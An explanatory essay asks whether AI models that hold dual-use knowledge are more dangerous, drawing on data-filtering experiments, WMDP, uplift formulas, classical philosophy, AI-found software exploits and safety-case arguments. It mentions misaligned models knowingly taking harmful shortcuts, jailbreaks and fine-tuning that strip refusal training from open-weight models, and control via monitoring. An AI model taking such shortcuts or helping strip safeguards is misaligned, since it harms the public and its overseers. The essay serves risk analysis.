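# Is an AI that knows how to cause harm more dangerous than one that does not?

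## The terms of the question

Dual-use knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. An engineer who knows what keeps a bridge up also knows what would bring it down, and much of biology, chemistry and computer security is dual-use too. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text that contain much of this knowledge. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about whether a model that has learned it is more dangerous than one that has not, and about whether anyone should try to keep it out of models.

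In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to comparing language models that differ only in dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch with the same design, the same number of parameters (6.9 billion of the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) and the same amount of training text (550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words). One model learned from the whole collection. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that touched on dual-use biology. The filtered models scored about the same as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They did clearly worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and no better than chance on the stricter form of that test. The models' training differed slightly in one other way, because the filtered models had to repeat a little of their remaining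 text to reach the same total.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, built similar pairs of protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of sentences. In each pair, only one model's training data included viral proteins. Viral proteins were the forget domain, where performance was meant to fall, and all other proteins were the retain domain, where it was meant to stay the same.

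The phrase "knows how to cause harm" covers several different things, and the experiments directly vary only one of them. The unfiltered model in each pair may still be the more dangerous one.

### Facts, capability, propensity and access

A model can contain facts relevant to causing harm. It can have the capability to act on them, meaning that attempts by the model or its user succeed. It can have a propensity to act on them, meaning that it is inclined to do so when it can. The model or its user can also have the access and materials that the act requires. Any of these can be present without the others.

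A language model learns facts mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token a little more likely, and the process repeats billions of times. Good prediction depends on facts about the world, so the parameters come to encode them. Nobody chooses these facts one by one. A modern training set has at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a developer who wants a model to lack knowledge of some subject has to remove documents about it in bulk before training (pretraining data filtering) or try to remove the knowledge from the trained model (unlearning).

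Researchers usually test whether a model holds hazardous facts with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has roughly four thousand multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Publishing questions about hazardous knowledge itself would have helped spread it, so the test asks about its precursors, neighbours and components. Li, Pan and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public test tracks knowledge of the more hazardous facts.

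A WMDP score is evidence only about which facts a model knows. Li and colleagues themselves note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that would help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is also a flawed test of facts, because some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, where blind guessing would score 25%. Their own unfiltered model scored only slightly higher, at about 50%, so they also used stricter versions of the test, one of which drops every question that other models could guess from the options alone.

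*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) instead criticizes how researchers pair WMDP, whose questions cover hazardous material, with separate tests of general usefulness that have no matching questions. A good result on both does not show that a model can still handle the benign uses of the concepts whose harmful uses it has lost.

Capability differs from factual recall more than the word "knows" suggests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capability as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. The difference is large in biology, where *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats these as distinct technical achievements: predicting a protein's function, designing a working protein, producing a sequence as long as a genome, constructing a viable organism, and producing one with hazardous properties. A model could do very well on WMDP and be unable to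 do any of the later ones.

Conversely, a model can lack a fact and still use it once a person or a search tool supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Harmful capabilities are also hard to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

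Propensity, or how inclined a system is to do what it can do, is a separate matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition, calls for tests of both capability and propensity, because estimating how likely harm is requires both. Refusal training, in which the developer further trains a pretrained model to decline harmful requests, acts on propensity. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant trained to follow written principles that forbid answers that might help someone cause large-scale harm.

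The facts mostly stay in the parameters, though, and jailbreaks, prompts worded to get past the refusal, can bring them out. An ignorant model and a refusing model may therefore be equally unhelpful when asked a dangerous question, but they differ in how much work it takes to get a useful answer. The remedies for dangerous knowledge and harmful inclinations also differ. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training documents works on precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but does much less about inclinations such as toxicity, which don't require precise facts.

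Risk also depends on access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that two identical models can carry different risks if one sits in an isolated test environment while the other talks to users and operates software. A model that only produces text still has some influence, since people act on what they read. For a human attacker, access also means equipment, money, and materials that suppliers will not sell to just anyone. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether standard tests can serve the European Union's AI rules, says of cyberattacks that knowledge of software vulnerabilities becomes actively dangerous once a system can also operate computers and tends to disregard rules.

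Releasing a model's weights affects access to it more than any other decision a developer makes. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests and ban users, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. The user can delete the screening software and undo refusal training by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a few hundred steps can be enough, at negligible cost. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that assessors judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning, and treat it as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability, as released, than a closed model would. When a determined user wants to misuse an open-weight model, the danger depends much more on what the model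 knows, and how easily someone could teach it what it doesn't, than on its good inclinations.

### Three routes to harm

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, sort the dangers of AI partly by who, if anyone, is the adversary. Three of their groups matter here:

- **Misuse.** A person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, for example to attack critical infrastructure.
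- **Misalignment.** The model, in the course of its own task, does something harmful that it knows its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes.** The model does damage because it does not know that what it is doing is harmful. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut.

(They also describe structural risks, which arise between many people, organisations and systems, and which no change to a single model would have prevented.)

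More knowledge makes misuse worse because a person can get more out of the model. It also makes misalignment worse, since a model can take a harmful shortcut only if it knows the shortcut exists. But more knowledge may reduce the danger from mistakes, and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities as one remedy for them.

It is less clear how much this should count in favour of knowledgeable models. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from the other two, because ordinary safety engineering handles mistakes fairly well. That weakens the argument about catastrophes more than the argument about everyday damage. The agent in their example also lacked a fact about the condition of one power line, which it could have known without knowing how to attack a grid. But a model that deals with unfamiliar equipment probably needs a more general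 sense of what breaks it, and that begins to resemble the knowledge needed to cause harm.

Reducing the risk of harm by one route can raise it by another. A system that reliably does what people want is also useful to people who want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

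### Extra expected harm

To compare a model that has some knowledge with a model that lacks it, one needs a common measure. For misuse it is this:

*extra expected harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success*

The formula simplifies the one that Clymer and colleagues use. **Attempts** are serious tries over some period, usually a year. Clymer and colleagues count only those in which a novice spends more than two weeks, which excludes idle curiosity. **Harm per success** is the expected number of deaths, or the financial damage, when an attempt works. It depends on both the attacker and how well society can respond.

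The term in brackets is the uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's chance of success compared with what they could otherwise use, including textbooks, search engines, helpful acquaintances and other models. If a model only repeats what an hour of searching would turn up, its uplift is close to zero, however alarming the text looks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead defines uplift as the chance with AI divided by the chance without it. A ratio can mislead here because doubling a tiny chance gives the same figure as doubling a substantial one, even though the resulting numbers of successful attacks are very different. Subtracting one chance from the other distinguishes the two cases.

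An attack usually has several steps, and all of them have to work. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore write the chance of success as a product:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*

Each *p* is the chance of completing one step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If a model's knowledge greatly raises *p₁*, but *p₂* stays near zero because it depends on manual skill or scarce materials, then *P* and the uplift also stay near zero. If the missing fact was the only real obstacle, the same knowledge could make nearly all the difference between failure and success. Much of the argument about dangerous knowledge is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

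"With the model" must also account for safeguards, because it means the model as an attacker can actually access it. Clymer and colleagues treat refusals and account bans as adding time to an attempt, since an attacker has to get around them, and some people will give up. With an open-weight model, that added time can shrink to almost nothing.

The formula holds the number of attempts and the harm per success fixed, a convenient simplification that is probably not quite true. Anterola and colleagues note that AI could change both, for instance by making attacks cheap enough for more people to try. Their fuller version calculates attempts × chance × harm with and without AI, then takes the difference. They also multiply by an exposure factor for the form of release, set at 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. They describe the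 numbers in their cyber model as illustrative guesses, and they found the evidence for biology too thin to support a threshold at all. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers an estimate for lone attackers, but any such estimate depends on uncertain inputs, and multiplying many guesses together can produce a large error.

The formula also covers the other two routes if "attempts" means the occasions on which the model acts and "success" means that harm occurs. For mistakes, the term in brackets can then be negative, because a model that knows what is harmful may make harmful mistakes less often than one that does not.

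Even if knowledge adds to the expected harm, whether a model should have it also depends on the benefit lost by removing it. A vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist may ask some of the same questions. In computer security the overlap is wide enough that, as Li and colleagues concede, unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

Three positions recur in the debate. The first, capability-hazard reasoning, is that mastery of a domain brings the power to damage it, so assessors should judge a model first by the worst its capabilities would allow, and only then by its propensities and safeguards. The second is that developers should keep dangerous knowledge out of models where they can. The third, the main alternative to the second, is that developers should leave the knowledge in and limit who may use it and for what. Advocates of these positions disagree about whether a lack of knowledge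 is what stops attackers, whether harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge, whether a model that lacks harmful knowledge will continue to lack it, and whether knowing how to do harm changes how a model behaves.

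## Why mastering a domain brings the power to damage it

The argument that an AI's capabilities make it dangerous rests on a much older claim, that whoever knows how to protect a thing also knows how to harm it. Socrates argues for this claim in two of Plato's dialogues and reaches an absurd conclusion both times. Aristotle later worked out which part of the argument was sound.

### The guard and the thief

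In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus ends up saying that in peacetime a just man is mainly useful for keeping money safe. Socrates argues that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one. Likewise, the person who best knows how to guard against a disease is also best at passing it on unnoticed, and the man who is good at stealing a march on the enemy is also good at guarding an army. He concludes that a skilful guardian of anything is also a skilful thief of it, so the just man, as an expert at guarding money, is "a kind of thief", and Polemarchus admits that he no longer knows what he meant.

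The conclusion moves from what the just man can do to what he is, but being able to rob a bank does not make someone a bank robber. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, comments that Plato committed the fallacy on purpose, and that Aristotle answered it by distinguishing a faculty from a habit. A faculty can be used for opposite ends, while a habit is a settled way of acting, so the distinction is close to the one between capability and propensity.

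The comparisons also run in different directions. The boxer and the general are good at defending because they are good at attacking. Only the disease example goes from defence to attack, which is the direction Socrates needs for his guard. Whether skill at defence brings skill at attack is partly an empirical question, and for AI models in computer security the answer changed in 2026.

Plato's *Hippias Minor* adds a reason to think that doing harm takes knowledge. Hippias, a travelling teacher, believes that truthful people and liars are opposite types. Socrates asks him who could lie best about the product of three and seven hundred. Hippias is good at arithmetic, so he could give a wrong answer every time he wanted to. Someone who can't multiply might try to lie and give the right answer by accident. The person best able to tell the truth about numbers is therefore also best able to lie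 about them. An ignorant person can still do harm, since he will also give wrong answers when he means to be honest, but he can't do it reliably.

Socrates then argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't help it, and that a physician who harms patients on purpose has a better medical mind than one who harms them through incompetence. If justice is also a power or a kind of knowledge, then the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias cannot agree, and Socrates replies that he cannot accept his own conclusion either. The trouble comes from treating justice as a skill like running. Cheating on purpose does not show that someone is honest in the way that limping on purpose shows that they can walk properly.

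Neither dialogue explains why knowledge works in both directions. Aristotle offers an explanation in *Metaphysics*, using an example similar to the bridge. He writes that the same potency is one "of building and throwing down". Heat can only heat, and wholesome food can only make people healthier. Knowledge is different, he argues, because it consists in grasping an account of something, and that account covers both the thing and its absence. A doctor who understands what a healthy body needs also understands what happens to a body that lacks it. He adds that the account doesn't apply to both in the same way. Medicine is about health, and disease comes into it as the lack of health.

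A power to produce opposite effects can't work automatically, the way heat warms a cold object on contact. If medical knowledge worked like that, it would produce health and disease in the same patient at once, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that something else, desire or will, must decide which effect occurs. Even then, people exercise the power only when the thing it acts on is present and in a suitable state. Harm therefore has three separate conditions: the knowledge, the desire to use it harmfully, and a suitable target within reach. These correspond fairly well to capability, propensity and access.

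A model can be useful for both building and destroying without being an agent, because the person using it can supply the desire. According to *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026), some philosophers now hold the stronger view that two-way powers are what distinguish agents from everything else, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on it.

### The argument in steps

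Put in terms of AI, the argument is roughly this:

1. A model that has mastered a domain can predict how the systems in it will respond to many different changes, including changes that would make them fail.
2. Those predictions are the same whether the person using them wants the system to work or to fail.
3. Anyone who can predict which changes would make a system fail can work out how to damage it.
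4. Therefore, a model that has mastered a domain has the power to damage the systems in it, or gives that power to its user.

The common further claim that such a model is more dangerous than one without the mastery needs additional premises.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of mastery. An engineer hasn't mastered bridges if she can't predict what would happen when a beam is too thin. But this means the argument is about understanding, and a model can have a lot of facts without much understanding. It might recall the dimensions of a thousand bridges and be unable to predict how an unfamiliar one would behave.

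### A toy bridge

A small example illustrates Premise 2. Suppose a bridge's weight is carried by five beams and bars, called members, and the bridge falls if any one of them fails. An engineer has worked out each member's load on a busy day and its capacity, the most it can carry before failing, both in kilonewtons (ten kilonewtons is about the weight of a one-tonne car). She then sorts the members by safety margin, which is capacity divided by load.

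| Member | Load (kN) | Capacity (kN) | Safety margin | Share of its strength it can lose before failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deck beam | 300 | 360 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Left diagonal | 400 | 600 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Right diagonal | 400 | 800 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Bottom chord | 500 | 1,250 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Top chord | 450 | 1,350 | 3.0 | 67% |

The engineer can see from the top row what to strengthen. If traffic growth raises every load by a little over 20%, the deck beam will fail first. If she raises its capacity from 360 to 600, the bridge can take 50% more load than it does now before the left diagonal fails. If she strengthens any other member instead, she gains nothing, because the deck beam will still fail at 20%.

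A saboteur can see from the same row what to cut. He could bring down the bridge by removing about a sixth of the deck beam's strength, but he would have to remove two thirds of the top chord's. Without the table, he might have wrongly guessed that the bottom chord was the weak point because it carries the most load, and the engineer might have wasted the budget on the same guess.

The division in the fourth column gives the same result no matter who does it or why, so premise 2 holds exactly here. The example also shows two limits on what mastery provides. First, general knowledge of structures lets someone fill in the last two columns, but somebody has to get the loads and capacities of this particular bridge from drawings or an inspection. Second, the engineer has to get all five rows right, while the saboteur can stop after one.

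### Changing a penalty into a reward

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, once tested premise 2 almost literally. It had built software that invents new molecules and scores them with predictions learned from earlier data. Normally a molecule scores higher if it seems likely to act on the intended target in the body, and lower if it seems likely to be toxic. In 2021 a Swiss conference invited the company to speak about how people might misuse such technology. The company's scientists changed the penalty for predicted toxicity into a reward and ran the software again.

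Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that in less than six hours, on the company's own server, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. The scientists had spent decades using computers to look for medicines, and wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them before the invitation.

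They did not make any of these molecules. *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post from the company, adds that they tested nothing and did not look into whether some of the new molecules could be made at all. They considered the reappearance of known agents enough validation. The figure of 40,000 therefore counts predictions. Some of the molecules are probably on the list because the software was wrong about them, since a search for extreme scores tends to pick out errors in the desired direction.

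*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, describes them as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system and how many candidates the search then yields. The review argues that the hazard does not depend on whether these particular molecules are toxic. That seems right as a defence of premise 2, but it is less convincing about the actual danger, which does depend on whether anyone could make the molecules and whether they would work.

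In Aristotle's terms, the prediction of toxicity was the knowledge, and the sign in front of it corresponded to desire. The scientists changed only the sign. In systems for biology, the same knowledge can also serve opposite aims. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that helps design antibodies against a virus could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Such models increasingly replace trial and error in the laboratory with prediction, which saves time for either purpose.

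Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, makes the broader claim in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people use the same information to create a bioweapon as to create an antidote or a vaccine. The toxicity experiment doesn't support a claim that general. It concerned one kind of prediction with two obvious uses, and a weapon-maker needs much more than that prediction.

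### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Premise 3 moves from predicting a failure to causing one. In computer security, these are separate tasks. The first is finding a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker might be able to use. The second is writing an exploit, working code that uses the flaw, for instance to take control of the machine. For a while, AI models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at writing exploits.

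The evidence comes mainly from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and initially released it only to selected partners. They compared it with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, by running each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source software projects. They graded the worst crash the model produced in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

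Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once, and it never went higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. It therefore produced two to four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6 at the two lowest tiers, depending on whether the counts for Opus 4.6 overlap, and it was the only one of the two to reach tier 5.

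A test on the web browser Firefox separated finding flaws from exploiting them even more clearly, because it started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found itself. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and got partway in another 29. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

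Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do any of this, and that its offensive skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing flaws. If they are right, Opus 4.6 probably lacked general programming skill rather than secret offensive knowledge. It could already find the flaws but couldn't complete a long, delicate piece of programming, and the ability to do that is useful for nearly everything programmers do.

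This is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders could not check most of it at the time. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so the researchers withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their files, which will let others confirm later that the files existed. A model that was "not explicitly trained" in a skill may also still have been exposed to it, and training data that covers a large share of the world's public code and text presumably includes a lot about computer security. Still, many of the flaws were previously unknown, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. A model can't recall a flaw that nobody has described, so finding these is good evidence of the kind of understanding premise 1 requires.

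Tests from outside Anthropic support the main finding, although Anthropic helped run them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built from 41 known, since-repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The benchmark divides writing an exploit into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. Every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the next stage, and in the standard set-up only Mythos Preview reached the last stage, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws. On ExploitGym, a second benchmark of 898 repaired flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15, both with the software's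 extra protections switched off.

Even Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. Carlini and colleagues describe one in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart. The model could have used it to crash the host machine, but failed to turn it into a working exploit. So premise 3 is too strong as it stands. A person or model that can predict a failure can cause it only if they can also carry out the steps in between, and they may gain that ability later or never.

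### One flaw or every step

How much this matters depends on the kind of damage. An attacker who wants to wreck something that already exists, like the saboteur in the bridge example, may need to find only one weak point. But a person building a weapon is in the engineer's position and has to get everything right, because a weapon with one bad component may not work at all.

Suppose a task has ten parts, and a model understands each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that it understands all ten is

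*0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%*

and the chance that it understands at least one is

*1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999, or 99.99%.*

The same patchy knowledge is almost useless for one purpose and almost certain to be enough for the other. Other levels of understanding give these results:

| Chance of understanding each part | All ten parts | At least one part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00001% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 99.99% |
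| 0.9 | 35% | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 90% | over 99.99% |

When an attacker needs to find only one flaw, a mediocre model is nearly as useful as an excellent one, so further learning adds little danger. When every step of an attack must work, the chance of success stays tiny for much of the model's learning and then climbs steeply. With ten independent steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 0.6 to 0.9 makes complete success nearly sixty times as likely.

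The independence assumption exaggerates the contrast, because a model that understands one part of a subject is more likely to understand the next. In the extreme case, where it understands either everything or nothing, both chances are 60%. Real subjects presumably fall between that extreme and full independence.

The search that uncovered the old OpenBSD flaw needed to succeed only once. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on the system about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50. The flaw would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet traffic. Nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, but running the model so many times made that unnecessary.

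Redundancy makes the attacker's task harder. If some of the same ten parts back up others, the attacker must understand every part in a group to make the system fail. With five pairs, the chance that the model understands both members of at least one pair is 1 − (1 − 0.6²)⁵, or about 89%. With two groups of five, the chance falls to 15%. If all ten parts back one another up, it is 0.6%, the same as for building something with ten steps, because the attacker can no longer succeed by finding one flaw and must get every step right.

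Many important systems have some redundancy. A bridge designer can arrange the members so that if one breaks, the others take up its load. Chrome surrounds V8 with a sandbox meant to contain an attacker who has already got past V8's own defenses. On ExploitBench, models other than Mythos Preview got stuck at the sandbox. But backups help only if they fail independently. If a thousand servers run the same program, a flaw that crashes one can crash them all.

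A task with many steps also becomes easier if the attacker can try again. Suppose each try at a step has a 60% chance of working, failures are due only to chance, and the attacker gets three tries per step. The chance of completing a given step rises to 94%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 0.6% to 52%. Software allows this kind of retrying. Carlini and colleagues used a standard tool that shows at once whether a crash is genuine, so a model could test a guess, discard it and make another.

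Trial and error is much harder in biology. In the Irish Times article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, says that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically require slow and costly laboratory experiments. He is talking about assessing models, but an attacker would also face slow feedback, and would need practical skills that are hard to learn from text. This may be partly why models learned to write long exploits first. An exploit also has many steps, but each attempt is cheap and gives a quick result.

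The toxicity experiment belongs in the same category as the weapons, because a list of candidate molecules is only part of a design. Someone would still have to make one of the molecules and find a way to use it, and the experiment provides no evidence about how likely they would be to succeed at either step.

### From power to danger

A model that understands a domain well enough to protect the systems in it will tend to gain the ability to damage them. It will gain that ability early if exploiting a single flaw is enough to cause damage, and later if many steps have to succeed. A developer who wants a model that is excellent at repairing software should therefore expect it to become good at attacking software too, even if nobody intended it.

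Mastering a domain doesn't imply that someone is likely to damage it. Socrates's guard could steal the money, but he might guard it faithfully for forty years. Mastery doesn't imply access either, since an engineer who knows which beam to cut still has to reach the bridge. We would need separate evidence to show that a model is likely to misuse its mastery, or that the people who can use the model are likely to do so.

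Net danger also depends on uplift. In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) objected to the toxicity experiment on roughly these grounds, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" given how many we already have. Someone who can't make any of the known agents gains little from a list of new ones. The objection is weaker for an attacker who could make a known agent but whom the authorities are already watching for. There is some evidence of uplift in software. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote about a company's own staff, with no comparison group, but it is hard to see how they would have done it without the model.

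A better reason for assessing capability first is that acquiring power usually takes much longer than changing its purpose. The drug-design software depended on years of accumulated data and methods, and its owners redirected it by altering how it scored molecules. The original designers' good intentions offer little protection against someone else who can make such a change, though they offer more while the designers keep control. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals said it had not licensed the software to anyone and would never share the molecules, although people wrote to ask for them.

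## The case for models that lack dangerous knowledge

If a capability takes years to acquire but only minutes to redirect to a new purpose, developers have a good reason to limit the capability itself. For AI models, this means leaving out dangerous knowledge. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, a report on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, Goldman (2025) asked whether stopping a model from helping with a biological weapon could be "as simple as never teaching it how". Stephen Casper, who worked on the experiments, said the goal was models that are "not only safe off the shelf, but also resist harmful tampering".

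### True information that does harm

The idea behind this position predates language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) points out that almost nobody defends ignorance in general, but people often cultivate it in special cases. Courts keep some evidence from juries, journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and drug trials don't tell patients whether they are taking the drug. Someone can value knowledge highly and still think that some of it shouldn't be shared with everyone.

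Several of the hazards in Nick Bostrom's catalogue apply to AI models. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that lets a well-prepared person work out the details alone. Even learning that something is possible, as the world learned about nuclear bombs in 1945, makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent option among many that are already public, which shortens an adversary's search through the countless ways to do harm.

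Pretraining data filtering probably works best against data hazards, because a long, exact sequence is hard for a model to guess if it hasn't seen it. Ideas are harder to filter out, since they fit in a sentence and turn up in news stories and novels. A model can also create an attention hazard when a user asks it to compare published options, even if no single document compares them.

Bostrom's paper shows that true information can be dangerous, but he did not argue for any policy. He explicitly set aside how common and serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. We need further arguments to show that developers should keep any particular piece of information out of a model.

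### Nuclear and biological precedents

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers making and using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate power. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. This applies even to information that a private citizen works out without seeing a government document, and the information stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Pretraining data filtering similarly treats a whole subject as hazardous by default.

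In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication. Six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

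Morland's article suggests that a patient outsider can reconstruct at least part of a secret from open material. The lawsuit also made the article far more famous than it would otherwise have been. Bostrom warns that concealment can draw attention in this way, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But the Morland case provides little evidence about whether nuclear secrecy has prevented any harm, because readers of *The Progressive* still lacked the materials and industry to build a hydrogen bomb after the article came out.

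In the life sciences, where researchers publish most of their work, the US government has relied more on review than on secrecy. A 2012 policy defined dual-use research of concern, roughly, as life-science research reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a broad and serious threat, for example to public health or agriculture. The word "directly" narrows the definition considerably, because almost any biology could contribute to harm eventually. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, the president signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it.

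This line is hard to draw, which should concern developers who filter training data. A research institution can ask a committee to consider one project at a time, but these developers have to apply a similar judgement automatically to hundreds of millions of documents.

Critics of filtering are right that secrecy has a mixed record, but leaving a paper out of a training set does not stop anyone from publishing or reading it. Filtering therefore avoids most of the drawbacks of the born-secret rule, though it gives up much of the protection, since an attacker can still find the paper in a library. Filtering also creates a hazard, because it gathers the dangerous documents into a convenient collection that the developer must guard or destroy.

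Filtering may be useful even if it doesn't keep dangerous knowledge secret permanently. In his discussion of military research, Bostrom expects a leader's discoveries to leak out eventually and treats the length of the lead as what matters. Filtering that delays a dangerous capability by two years could be worthwhile if people use those years to prepare defences.

### Inability instead of trust

A model that cannot do something need not be trusted not to do it. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, make this idea precise. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that developers could use:

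- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching.
- **Control:** the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, its failures to refuse dangerous requests matter much less. This is an advantage because it is hard to prove that a model will reliably refuse. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. At the usual 95% level of confidence, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If users then send ten million such requests, as many as 3,000 could succeed. This calculation assumes that users are no better than the testers at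 writing jailbreaks, although there are many more users and some are very persistent.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, called inability the simplest and best understood safety argument, and wrote that developers largely relied on it at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer draws several red lines, each marking a dangerous capability, and gives evidence that the system does not cross them. In full, Clymer and colleagues give the argument these premises:

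1. A red team, a group that plays the part of the attackers, has identified ways in which users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them.
2. The red team has designed safe substitute tasks such that a system unable to do the tasks could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on how to do them.
4. Such fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has.
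5. The system will continue to fail the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans, compared with real attackers and with the system.

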